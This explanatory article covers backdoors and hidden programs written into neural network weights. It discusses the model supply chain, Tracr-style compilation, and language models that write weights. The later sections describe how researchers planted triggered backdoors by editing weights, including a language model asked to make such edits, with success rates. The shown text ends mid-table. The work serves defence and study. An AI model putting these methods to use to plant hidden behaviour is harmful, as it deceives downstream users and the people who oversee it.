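# Hand-written programs hidden in neural network weights

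## How a model reaches its users and where it can be altered

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends almost entirely on a long list of numbers, called its weights. Training normally sets these weights by running the network on many examples and adjusting them slightly after each batch until the outputs are close to the desired ones. But a person can also work out some of the weights and write them directly into the file that stores them. If those weights make the network follow a rule that its users don't know about, the network contains a hidden program. Most of the research concerns one kind, the backdoor (also called a trojan), which is hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs chosen by whoever planted it.

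The possibility of a hidden program matters because most people who use a model did not make it. Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, had more than 2.5 million public models in February 2026, according to a guest commentary for the British think tank RUSI. Anyone can download one of these models, change it and upload the result.

### What happens when a model runs

In a February 2026 post on detecting backdoors, Microsoft describes a language model as two things: weights, which are large tables of numbers, and code that turns those tables into outputs. The code first converts the input (a sentence, a picture, a loan application) into a row of numbers. It passes the row through a series of layers, each made of many small units. A unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. A common choice is to replace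 negative sums with zero, so that the unit computes

max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

where the x's are the incoming numbers and the w's and b are weights. The results feed the next layer, and the last layer's numbers are the answer, for example one score for "approve" and one for "refuse". A large language model repeats this for each word or word fragment it produces, with billions of weights.

A reader who finds 0.37 in the file learns only that one unit adds 0.37 times some incoming number to its sum. The meaning of that incoming number depends on the earlier layers, and the effect of the sum depends on the later ones. In ordinary source code, a programmer who wanted to approve every loan for one unusual amount would have to write a condition, and a reviewer could find the line. In a weight file, the same condition is a handful of numbers among millions that look like them, with no names or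 comments.

Researchers have ways to trace what parts of a network compute, but *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) points out that these methods require running the network, seeing its internal states, or both. Few people have tried working from the weights alone, which is closer to reading a program than to watching it run. *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a post by Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, contrasts models with ordinary software, where it says an analyst with the right tools can recover a full description of what a program does without its source code. That is a little generous to software analysis, which is slow and often partial, but nobody has a comparable procedure for a large model.

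### A bank tests a loan classifier

A buyer can learn so little from reading the file that they will probably test the model instead. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with testing through the example of a bank that hires an outside company, "Snoogle", to train a loan classifier. The classifier approves or refuses each loan based on the customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount. The bank runs it on cases held out for checking, gets the accuracy it paid for and finds nothing wrong.

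Snoogle, however, has built in a mechanism that approves any application changed slightly in a certain way, for example in the last digits of the requested amount. It can then sell customers a "profile-cleaning" service that tells them which digits to change.

The altered digits are the trigger, the feature of an input that switches a backdoor on. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the planted behaviour, which here means the share of doctored applications that the classifier approves. Clean accuracy, the only thing the bank measured, is accuracy on inputs without the trigger. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) prefer to report how much a backdoor lowers clean accuracy, because the raw figure also depends on how good the model was to begin with.

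Held-out cases are a poor way to find a backdoor with a rare trigger. If a share p of ordinary applications contains the trigger, a test on n random applications misses it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a billion and n is 10,000, the chance that any test case sets off the backdoor is about one in 100,000. Even if one did, a single strange approval among 10,000 decisions would look like an ordinary mistake. Testing ten times as many applications raises the chance of triggering the backdoor only to about one in 10,000.

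The bank's access determines how much more it could do. With black-box access, it can run the classifier on any application, real or invented, but cannot see the weights. With white-box access, it has the model's full description, including every weight. (Writers on attacks often use these terms for what the attacker can see, but Goldwasser and colleagues use them for what the inspector can see.) In either case, Snoogle has a secret backdoor key that the bank lacks. With the key, Snoogle can use a short procedure to turn any application x into a nearby application x′ that the classifier decides the other way. Goldwasser and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some such backdoors are undetectable by any efficient black-box test and, in certain simple networks, by any efficient white-box test as well.

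### From training to the user

Several people or organizations have usually handled a downloaded language model before it reaches its user. Clifford and colleagues mapped the route from the raw data to the operating system of the machine that runs the model. They marked 24 points where an attacker could insert a backdoor and 24 where a defender could look for one. A typical user can inspect only a few of these points.

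**Training.** Anyone who supplies the data, writes the training code or controls the machines can influence the weights. Less obviously, so can anyone who controls the order of the training examples or the random numbers from which training starts. Users of the finished model can verify almost none of what the developer publishes about this process.

**Fine-tuning.** A second party often trains the model further on a smaller dataset to suit it to a particular task. This can change any weight, but the fine-tuned model also inherits what was already in the base model. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) counts tampering with the base model as a separate risk that arises before fine-tuning begins. If the base model is public, a user can subtract its weights from those of the fine-tuned model to see which ones changed. Legitimate fine-tuning also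 changes many weights, so the difference alone is little evidence of tampering.

Some popular downloads are models that have been edited to stop them from refusing requests. In *Backdooring Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes a warning from the company ProjectDiscovery that people download these modified weights without verifying what is inside. The company poisoned a small open model to see what adding a backdoor would require, then did the same to a model with 7 billion weights. The larger model leaked a software project's credentials when the trigger appeared and answered every other request normally.

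**Adapters.** An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a user loads alongside a base model, which avoids distributing a whole new copy of the model. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that a malicious adapter can change behaviour without altering the base weights. Confirming that the base file is genuine therefore doesn't verify the adapter. Some systems also combine several models, adapters and prompt templates while they run. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) lists this as one reason that methods for signing ordinary software are poorly suited to models.

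**Conversion.** Full-size weights are too large for many computers, so somebody, usually a third party, rounds them to fewer digits. This is called quantisation, and many people run the rounded file instead of the original. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) asked whether an outsider could repeat the conversion and get the same file, bit for bit. They took the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a format popular for running language models on personal machines. They could score 198 of these, and none recorded enough information to pass their test. By comparison, over 96% of the packages in Debian, a free operating system, rebuild identically.

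No repository could have passed on the file's metadata alone, because GGUF has no field for the compiler and processor settings that turned out to matter, and the accompanying documentation did not fill the gap. When Liu and Tsai supplied two missing settings themselves, they reproduced seven of eight files from four repositories on standard PC processors. The obstacle is therefore largely one of record-keeping and could shrink. But an exact match would prove only that the conversion was faithful, not that the weights were free of tampering beforehand.

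An uploader can replace a model file in a public repository, and so can anyone who takes over the uploader's account or the site. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) argue in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* that some of these risks have already led to real attacks. In the slides for their talk, Meiklejohn and colleagues apply a standard chart of eight threats to open-source software to models almost unchanged, with "train" in place of "build" and "model hub" in place of "package registry".

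The first remedy is the digital signature, which lets a user confirm that a file is the one its publisher released. A common format for signing models exists, and the chip maker NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), operators still have to set up the check on download by hand. If publishers sign only the weights, the templates and settings distributed with them can still be changed. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) observes that signing the whole bundle, and checking it when the model runs, would prevent this. A signature confirms only a file's origin, so a publisher can still unknowingly sign and release a backdoored model.

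**The user.** In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) studied how developers use models from Hugging Face. Of 16,977 models that a security database had flagged, they found 3,757 named in public code on GitHub. They extracted recurring patterns of use from 1,156 of those code files and saw no sign in the patterns that anyone verified where a model came from. These figures are not counts of attacks, because the flags cover unsafe files and altered model structure, not suspicious weights, and the most-referenced flagged model is a test file from Hugging Face itself. The missing checks matter more, because a backdoor in the weights would pass through the same code unexamined.

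### Four kinds of tampering

Reports of "backdoored" or "malicious" models lump together tampering of quite different sorts.

| | What someone alters | What makes it act |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor learned from poisoned data | The training examples; ordinary training then sets the weights | A trigger in the input |
| Program written in by weight editing | The weights themselves, directly | An input that meets the program's condition |
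| Inert data stored in the weights (model steganography) | Digits of the weights that hardly affect the output | Nothing in the model; a separate program must extract the data |
| Code in the file or computation graph | The instructions stored with or beside the weights | Opening the file or running the model |

Poisoning and weight editing are the easiest pair to confuse, because both produce an ordinary-looking weight file and a model that misbehaves when triggered. An attacker can poison a model without ever seeing it, by getting examples into someone's training data, whereas editing requires no training data but does require access to the weights before the user receives them.

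Hand-written backdoors may also behave differently from trained ones. Microsoft found that when a backdoor is trained into a language model by poisoning, a fragment of the trigger phrase often sets it off, which helps a defender who is guessing at the trigger. This may not hold for hand-written backdoors, because an ordinary programmed condition responds only to the exact trigger.

The computation graph in the last row is the list of operations a computer performs to run the model. An attacker can change it, or add code to the file, without changing any weights. The malicious files that scanners have found on public repositories are of this kind. Conventional malware scanning is the first defence against them, but it does not protect against a rule encoded in the weights. Semgrep wrote in July 2026 that there was no public evidence that anyone had deliberately poisoned a widely used open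 model, but this is only mildly reassuring because detection is so weak.

### Thompson's compiler

Compilers, which translate source code into the machine code that computers run, have a version of this problem. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), Ken Thompson's Turing Award lecture, describes a compiler altered in two steps. The first alteration made it recognise the Unix login program and mistranslate it, so that login would also accept a password known to Thompson. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have spotted this, so the second alteration made the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both alterations whenever it translated a new copy of itself. After one such translation, Thompson could delete both alterations from the source. Every later compiler would still contain them, and login would stay compromised "with no trace in source anywhere". Thompson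 concluded that no amount of checking source code protects a person who runs untrusted code.

The argument applies literally to the many models that go through a compiler before they run on a phone or a server. Clifford and colleagues showed that a tampered compiler can add a backdoor at that stage. Inspecting the data and the trained weights beforehand won't reveal the backdoor, because it hasn't been added yet. Training is also loosely comparable to compiling, since it turns readable material into a product that people can't read.

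The comparison fails in other respects, mostly in ways that leave the defender worse off. *Reflections on Trusting Trust & AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that Thompson's backdoor disappears from the source but stays in the machine code, where a skilled reverse engineer can find and remove it. Weights offer no such fallback at present. Software can also be checked by rebuilding it. A note in an annotated edition of Thompson's lecture mentions a countermeasure to the compiler attack in which a second, independent compiler rebuilds the suspect one and the results are compared. This works when honest builds are identical to the last bit. Liu and Tsai could not establish that from the published records of model conversions, and conversion is a far smaller job than training.

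A corrupted compiler could also corrupt the tools that people use to examine machine code, to hide the evidence. According to the LessWrong essay, a neural network probably could not do anything similar in the foreseeable future. This gives defenders an advantage, because someone who opens a weight file sees the true numbers, although they still have to work out what those numbers compute.

Anyone who has to rely on a model that somebody else made has reason to ask whether a person can write a working program into a normal trained model without changing its everyday behaviour, and whether anybody else can find that program.

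## Turning a program into weights

A single unit can hold a simple rule. Suppose it receives two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 for "no" or 1 for "yes". Give both inputs the weight 1, set the constant b to −1, and the unit computes

h = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

where ReLU is the usual name for max(0, …). Only four inputs are possible:

| x₁ | x₂ | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
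| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the unit computes the logical "and". A person can work out the three numbers it needs on paper, so it needs no training.

A unit with weight −1 and constant 1 computes "not", turning 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. With enough "and" and "not" units, a person can build any rule about a fixed set of yes-or-no inputs. Units can also do arithmetic. If the next layer receives x₁, x₂ and h, one of its units can compute x₁ + x₂ − 2h, which is 0, 1, 1 and 0 for the four rows of the table. This is the last digit of the sum in binary, where 1 + 1 makes 10, and h is the digit to carry.

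For longer numbers, every later step has to add three digits, one from each number plus the carry. Their sum s lies between 0 and 3, and the new carry should be 1 when s is at least 2. Two units do this:

ReLU(s − 1) − ReLU(s − 2)

which is 0, 0, 1 and 1 for s = 0, 1, 2 and 3. With other constants, the same pair of units tests whether a whole number has reached any chosen threshold.

A network built this way needs more layers for longer numbers, because each step depends on the previous carry and the network can't keep looping until the work is done. It also needs inputs that are exactly 0 or 1. If x₁ and x₂ are both 0.7, h is 0.4, which is neither yes nor no. Few of the numbers inside a trained model are exact zeros and ones, so it is much easier to write a rule into an empty network than into a trained one.

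### RASP and Tracr

Today's large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or word fragments) and keeps a row of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer adds its results to this stream. Attention layers, which move information between tokens, alternate with feed-forward layers, which consist of units much like the one above and work on each token separately.

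In 2021 Gail Weiss and colleagues introduced RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a small programming language whose instructions roughly match these two kinds of layer. An elementwise instruction changes the value at each position, as a feed-forward layer does. For each position, a select-aggregate instruction selects other positions and averages their values, as an attention layer does. RASP began as a way to reason about what transformers can compute.

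Two years later, *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) turned such programs into actual weights. Its main example computes, at each position, what share of the letters so far are "x". For the input "xacx", a feed-forward layer marks each letter 1 if it is an x and 0 if not, giving 1, 0, 0, 1. An attention layer then averages the marks up to each position, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The compiled network keeps 14 numbers per token, of which 12 encode the input, one holds the mark and one holds the answer.

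The compiler, Tracr, first lists the program's operations and the dependencies between them. It works out what values each variable could take, then translates each operation separately into a ready-made block of units or attention. Finally, it assigns the blocks to layers and fills in the weight matrices. Each variable gets its own reserved place in the residual stream. Lindner and colleagues compiled several programs, including ones that sort numbers and check whether brackets balance.

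Researchers built Tracr to test interpretability methods, which are techniques for working out what a network computes. They can check an explanation of a compiled network against its source code, whereas nobody knows the right answer for a trained network. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) used Tracr to generate many pairs of programs and weights, then trained a model on those pairs to translate weights back into RASP.

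Compiled networks differ from trained ones in ways that make them easy to read. Lindner and colleagues describe theirs as potentially sparse (mostly zeros) and inefficient, because of all the reserved places. They also trained a step that compressed the residual stream into fewer numbers. The compressed networks dropped unneeded features and stored less important ones in overlapping combinations. Researchers call this overlap superposition, and it is one reason trained models are hard to read.

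### Programs inside larger models

RASP has no loops. According to *Loom* (2026), a later language, ALTA, adds them and compiles to Universal Transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly. *Loom* also describes a seven-layer transformer, designed by Tzamos at the company Percepta, that runs WebAssembly, a compact machine language used by web browsers. The transformer's weights hold only the interpreter, and the program arrives as input tokens. *Loom*'s own design also uses the same weights for every program. Someone who understood every weight in such a network would know which instructions it can execute, but not which program someone will run on it.

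All of these networks start empty, but in *Tracr-Injection*, Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025) added three RASP algorithms to a language model that already worked. They used distillation, training the model to imitate the compiled program, so the final weights came from training rather than direct calculation. They could still read the original code's variables from part of the residual stream. The model also did better than their comparison model on inputs unlike those in training.

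In *A CPU Inside an LLM*, Sah (2026) used no training and instead compiled circuits for adding, subtracting and multiplying into two ordinary language models, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B. The modified models reached 99.2% and 100% accuracy on six-digit problems, while the same models fine-tuned on 12,800 examples reached only 42% and 62%. The circuits stayed off in all 11,134 tests on text outside their task, and the models went on writing normal prose after giving an answer.

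Two difficulties explain why this took so long. Before each layer, a modern language model rescales the whole row of numbers by a factor that depends on the text and can vary more than 250-fold, so a 1 written into the row may reach the next gate as almost any positive number. Sah therefore sends a reference value alongside the data. Rescaling multiplies both by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. Sah also proves that one layer of the kind these models use can't make a clean yes-or-no decision at every scale, because its output shrinks towards zero with its input. The circuits therefore spread the decision over two layers.

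Finding room was harder. A compiler for empty networks can reserve places in the residual stream, but in a trained model the existing text processing uses every direction to some extent. If somebody clears K directions for a program, the average squared error this introduces is at least

σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σ_K

where the σ's are the K smallest amounts by which the model's internal numbers vary along independent directions. None of them is zero, so some information is always lost. When Sah tried to fit the circuits into the models' original width, the arithmetic failed (8% to 51% accuracy) or the language suffered. The working version adds new width instead: 1,140 extra numbers per token in Granite and 2,555 in Qwen, whose original width was 2,560. The circuits themselves use under 0.06% of the weights, but anyone who compares the model's dimensions with the published ones can see that something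 has been added.

A more conspicuous case is a language model inside another language model. In *LM²*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) trained a small story generator with whole-number arithmetic and on/off units, using the pair of ReLUs described above, so they could copy its calculations exactly into a larger model. The larger model's number format represents whole numbers exactly only up to 256, so they kept every intermediate value within that range. They added 40 layers in front of the original 24 in Qwen3.5-0.8B. The combined model takes up 18.1 GB, whereas the original would need about 1.6 GB at two bytes per weight. The added layers output exactly zero on ordinary text and can also run without the rest of the model.

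Chawla and Dhiman compare their design with QwenPU, an earlier project that compiled a whole processor into a Qwen model and used it to run a different story generator written in C. QwenPU needs about 25,000 steps of the host model per character, while LM² needs one. But LM² predicts stories less well, at 1.145 bits per character against QwenPU's 0.894 (lower is better). Some of QwenPU's extra steps come from its generality, since its processor can in principle run other programs.

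### Language models that write weights

People designed all of these compilers. In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, could write working weights from a plain-language request. They called this weight-space programming. In the experiment most relevant to hidden programs, they gave Astra the rules of a simple video game and a network whose weights were all zero. Astra had to supply the weights in a single reply, without writing code, training anything or testing the network.

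A group at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, began repeating the work the next day. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, got similar results on two of the three games:

| Game | Astra's network, Takehi and colleagues | Trained network, 500 million steps | Astra's networks, Goworek and colleagues |
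|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 517 | 25 | 514, 550 and 307 |
| Asterix | 53 | 55 | 66 on average |
| Seaquest | 53 | 89 | 26 |

The trained network that lost so badly on Breakout was probably a weak baseline. Goworek and colleagues point to other researchers who reached about 679 with a tuned version of the same training method, PPO, though they may have scored the game differently. Seaquest came out at half the original figure, which may be chance given so few runs of each experiment.

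To test whether Astra was recalling a published Breakout network, Goworek and colleagues invented two versions of the game, one with left and right swapped and one upside down. The networks Astra wrote for these versions averaged 515 on both. Its network for the standard game scored 0.5 and 0.0 on them, so Astra must have written the new networks for the new rules.

In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) points out that Astra first designs a program (work out where the ball will land, move the paddle there) and then translates it into weights, as a compiler would. Maier regards this as a real ability but criticizes Takehi and colleagues for leaving out the obvious comparison with the same strategy written as ordinary code. Goworek and colleagues made that comparison, and the code won every time. Models released in July 2026 could already write excellent programs for these games, but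 their networks were poor. On Breakout, a program by Claude Opus 5 scored 580, while the model's networks scored about 31. Astra's networks keep between half and two thirds of its programs' scores, so the new skill is translating programs into weights. The best open-weight model tested, Kimi K3.1 Pro, lagged well behind, averaging 439 on Breakout with a program but only 19 to 68 with a network.

If Astra is compiling, it should do badly on tasks that have no program to compile. Goworek and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits, which people recognise easily but can't define by a short list of rules. Astra's three networks identified 49.6% of test images on average, far more than the 10% expected from guessing. Comparing each image with the average picture of every digit gets 82%, and a network of the same design trained on examples gets 97%. A compiler that works from a description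 alone needs a person or a model to supply the rule. For such fuzzy tasks, *Program-as-Weights* (2026) instead uses a compiler model that turns each description into a small add-on for a fixed language model with 0.6 billion weights, which has already learned a good deal about text.

Takehi and colleagues also report larger cases, including a Go-playing network with 1.5 million weights that Astra wrote. For this task, Astra could use the programming language Python. When Astra wrote the network without running it, the network beat two small trained opponents in 54% to 55% of games. With 50 trial runs, it beat them in more than 80%. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) applies the same idea to a network that steers a real tractor.

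### Reading the networks back

Astra's original Breakout network has 20,486 weights, but only 815 are non-zero. It uses six of the 32 units in its first layer. Many of its weights are very large, up to 1,000, which forces its decision units fully on or fully off and so avoids the half-on gates described earlier. In a network trained for the same game, nearly every weight is non-zero, the typical size is 0.08, and none reaches 9.

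Goworek and colleagues gave one of these written networks to two AI agents, one running Claude Opus 5.5 and one running Astra, and asked each to turn it back into a Python program. The agents had the game's rules and could analyse the network's weights with code, but were told not to run the network or simulate the game. The Claude agent took about six minutes and the Astra agent about four. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states the researchers tested. Across 1,000 games, the network and both programs had the same average score, 502.9.

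The agents also agreed on how the network worked. A pair of units registers the ball's direction, and four others compute which column it will reach after bouncing off the walls. The second layer then steers the paddle there. Nothing in the network responds to the bricks. The agents could reproduce the network's outputs even when the researchers told them nothing about the game. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model that can't write a strong Breakout network itself, decompiled this one perfectly.

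This is encouraging for anyone who has to inspect a small hand-written network, because reading it seems at least as easy as writing it. But the evidence is thin, because Goworek and colleagues did all their work in three days, the models they were testing wrote most of the code, and nobody had tried to make the networks hard to read.

Takehi and colleagues reported that Astra could identify the game a small network played from its weights when the network had been trained rather than written by hand. Goworek and colleagues confirmed this in 12 of 12 attempts for both Astra and Opus 5.5. When they shuffled the weights, both models' accuracy fell to chance, so the models were using the weights to get the answer.

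*LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (Goedecke, 2026) showed that the task is easier than it sounds. The network's inputs are squares on a grid, with labels such as "agent" and "moving objects". A few lines of code can colour each square by the size of the weights attached to it, and the resulting picture shows a maze, or a paddle at the bottom of the screen. Goedecke thinks a good human researcher could do everything in the original report. The results still stand, but there is much less reason to find them uncanny. This is little comfort to anyone worried about hidden programs, because a model that only matches a good researcher can still do the work far more often and more cheaply.

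Goworek and colleagues then trained networks on three games of their own. Astra recovered the layout of the board every time but usually missed how the game worked. In a whack-a-mole game, for instance, it found the nine holes and didn't notice which action hits the mole. (They also asked models to find tampered language models from the weights, with mixed results.)

*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* found a similar boundary in image classifiers of about 125,000 weights. Claude Opus 5.5 worked out from the numbers alone that one network had stopped training after about three updates, and that the outputs of another fell into two groups, which were in fact vehicles and animals. It then named the individual outputs by recalling the standard order of the classes in CIFAR-10, a well-known collection of small pictures. When the experimenter changed the order,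 Opus 5.5 still found the two groups but was wrong about all nine pairs it interpreted. It also mistook a network that classifies satellite images with 99.6% accuracy for one that classifies animal photographs, and identified the output for trees as "frog".

Most of these tests ran only once, with one model and no tools, and none of them involved writing or editing weights. They don't bear on Astra's game networks, but they are a reason to doubt a language model's fluent account of what a trained network is for, because part of that account may come from the model's familiarity with well-known datasets.

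### The edit to Qwen

In the result that drew most attention, Takehi and colleagues asked Astra to make a real language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, better at mathematics without training it. Astra changed 131,072 weights, 0.016% of the total, and the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Its score on an instruction-following test tripled.

The edit made Qwen loop less but taught it no mathematics. Qwen had a known tendency to repeat the same few lines until it ran out of space, which happened in 93% of its MATH-500 answers before the edit and 33% after. Astra tried the same thing on Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely loops, and barely improved it. Maier notes that Astra was run only once for each budget of trial runs, and that more trials did not always help. With a budget of 25, the score reached just 14.1%.

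Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, argues that a reader of the announcement would assume Astra had fixed Qwen just by looking at its weights. Astra worked that way in only three of the experiments, all on networks with at most 172,000 weights. For Qwen, Astra wrote Python programs and could run the model up to 50 times on batches of problems. Honnibal doesn't dispute the scores, but fairly objects that the announcement presents two quite different techniques as one deep ability.

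The edit itself turns out to be simple. Astra wrote pairs of short texts, one looping and one making progress, and compared the model's internal numbers on them. The average difference gives a direction, u, in which those numbers shift when the model loops. Astra then changed the output weights of two layers so that they pushed the other way. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, writes the change to each layer's weight matrix W as

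ΔW = u vᵀ

where v lists how much each column of the matrix changes. If h is the activity arriving at that matrix, the layer now adds (v · h) times u to its normal output, and nothing else. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, identify this as a special case of activation steering, an established technique in which researchers push a model's internal numbers along a chosen direction while it runs.

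Astra spent about eight hours choosing v by trial and error. Barry replaced that search with linear programming, a standard way to find the best solution under linear constraints, which took a couple of calculations of about a minute each. The resulting edit changed an eighth as many weights as Astra's and scored 51.7% on MATH-500, compared with 50.9% for Astra's in the same test. When Barry also replaced Astra's texts with a simple repetition detector, the score was still 47.8%. Wang and colleagues found that Astra's choice to use short invented texts instead of Qwen's real answers was a good one, so Astra did contribute something.

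Changing about one weight in 6,000 in the right way transformed how a language model behaved, and the method needs so little compute that it doesn't require a frontier model. But the edit is a push along one direction, which is far simpler than the programs that Tracr compiles.

### How far the ability extends

*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) measured these skills more broadly, with 42 tasks on networks with 2,000 to 7 billion weights. The agents worked in a sealed environment that counted every run of the network and blocked training. A score of 1 means a complete solution with no side effects. An edit that lowers the model's performance on unrelated questions by 10% loses a fifth of its score.

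| Task | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1-sol |
|---|---|---|
| Work out what a network does | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Repair a faulty network | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Tell impossible edits from difficult ones | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Write a network from nothing | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Shrink a network without using data | 0.21 | 0.22 |

The models' scores differed most on writing from scratch, where Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, scored 0.37 and DeepSeek v4-flash scored zero. The repair scores aren't quite comparable, because GPT-6.1-sol skipped four of the hardest tasks. No agent's repair of a language model came close to one fitted by training. The Claude models did no better than chance at judging whether a requested edit was possible. Marasini and colleagues gave zero to any run that their automatic checks flagged as possible cheating, including 11 of Opus's 77. They hadn't reviewed those runs, so the true scores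 may be somewhat higher.

The pattern fits the Turing Institute's results. Current models are good at building a small network when they have planned every part, but much less reliable at changing a large one that contains unplanned structure from training.

### Small compiled networks and large trained models

The older work on compilers has the same gap. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) lists several ways in which Tracr's transformers differ from ordinary ones. Their attention is all-or-nothing, they often have more layers than they need, and their rows of numbers are much wider than usual. Researchers have since built compiled transformers with more realistic weights, but as test cases for interpretability, not as parts of working language models.

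A network that is 96% zeros, or a model with 40 extra layers, is easy to notice without special tools. The exact programs that Sah and Chawla and Dhiman placed in language models work because they have their own added space, which shows in the model's dimensions. Vergara-Browne and Soto added no such space, but they had to train the model. The Qwen edit needed neither extra space nor training, but it contained little or no program.

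This offers little reassurance about backdoors, which are much easier to build than Sah's circuits. Those circuits had to get every digit right when adding six-digit numbers, while a backdoor only has to recognise one trigger and change one kind of output, and it can still be useful if it occasionally fails. The loss from clearing space in a trained model grows with the number of directions cleared, so a rule that needs only a few may do little damage to everything else. Researchers, and more recently language models, have written backdoors into trained networks without changing the networks' size.

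## Planting a triggered behaviour by editing a trained model

Early research on backdoors nearly always used poisoning. In 2020, Jacob Dumford and Walter Scheirer instead planted a backdoor in an image classifier by editing its weights directly. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, then tested direct editing on several kinds of network. Their attacker, like Snoogle in the loan example, has full access to a model that it will later hand to a customer. The attacker doesn't need the training data, only 50 to 250 similar examples.

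A trained network contains many units that hardly affect its answers. Hong and colleagues changed the weights around some of these units so that they respond strongly to a trigger and push the network towards giving every image that contains it the same chosen label. The trigger was a pattern added to the image, usually a small square in the corner. They tried this with four network architectures on four collections of images (handwritten digits, house numbers, small pictures of animals and vehicles, and faces of public figures).

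Every backdoored model that Hong and colleagues report had an attack success rate of at least 96%, and clean accuracy fell by no more than about 3 percentage points. These results exclude combinations where the trigger didn't suit the images, or where neither editing nor poisoning worked. The edits typically altered 3% to 10% of the units, rather than the weights, in each of the final, decision-making layers. For the faces and the pictures of animals and vehicles, they also adjusted the trigger to suit the network, which is presumably easier than making a network respond to a trigger chosen in advance.

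Editing needed much less data than poisoning. On the animal and vehicle pictures, editing reached a 100% success rate with 50 examples, while poisoning needed at least 1,000 to do about as well. Editing took a few minutes on the simpler networks and about an hour on the face recogniser.

### From images to text

A trigger in a sentence is harder to program than a square in the corner of a picture, because a language model represents the same word differently depending on the words around it. *BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by adapting knowledge editing, a family of techniques for changing single facts in a language model. These techniques treat part of each layer as a lookup table in which a pattern retrieves a stored response. BadEdit adds entries that link the trigger, in various contexts, to the response the attacker wants.

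The attacker downloads a public model, edits it and shares the result as an ordinary model. Li and colleagues edited GPT-2-XL and GPT-J, which have 1.5 billion and 6 billion weights. They used a rare, meaningless word as the trigger for four behaviours: labelling a film review as negative, labelling a news story as sport, naming Hungarian as a person's mother tongue, and answering in a negative tone whatever the topic. The attack success rate was between 96% and 100% before any further training, and most of the backdoors survived later training on clean data. The edits changed about 2% of the weights in GPT-2-XL and 3% in GPT-J. The editing required 15 examples and took two minutes for the smaller model and six for the larger.

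Accuracy on inputs without the trigger changed by at most about one percentage point, but the original models did so poorly on some of the tests that a drop in score couldn't show much damage. Before the edit, GPT-2-XL got 57.8% of film reviews right, while guessing would get about half. Its score with a few worked examples in the prompt is a better check, and that was 86.1% both before and after the edit.

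Poisoning did much worse with so little data. When Li and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on 15 poisoned examples, the backdoor worked on 74% of triggered reviews, and the model's score on an unrelated question-answering test fell by a quarter. Training on the full set of 67,349 examples raised the success rate to 99% but lowered the question-answering score even further.

### Asking a language model to make the edit

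Both of these methods require a specialist. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (Wang, Lu and Li, 2026) tested whether a plain-language request could replace the specialist, within weeks of Takehi and colleagues' post on weight-space programming. Wang, Lu and Li assumed that the attacker could already change the model's weights. They gave a general-purpose language model the weights of a target network and a description of the trigger and the response, and asked it to return an edited version of the weights. This editor received no examples of the task and no feedback on its work, and it could not run or train the target. It could look up public reference material about the target image networks and inspect the target language model's vocabulary.

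The edits targeted three models. The first was a handwritten-digit classifier with about 235,000 weights, and a white square in the corner of an image was meant to make it answer "0". The second was ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11 million weights, and a white square in the corner was meant to make it answer "airplane". The third was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with about half a billion weights, which sorted news stories into four topics. An extra word at the end of a story was meant to make it answer "Sports".

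GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all three. Wang, Lu and Li tested three versions of Qwen, two of which they had first trained on clean news stories:

| Target edited by Astra | Attack success rate, before and after | Clean accuracy, before and after | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier | 0.58% → 100% | 94.99% → 94.99% | 6 (under 0.01%) |
| ResNet-18 | 1.29% → 100% | 91.96% → 90.53% | 83,407 (0.75%) |
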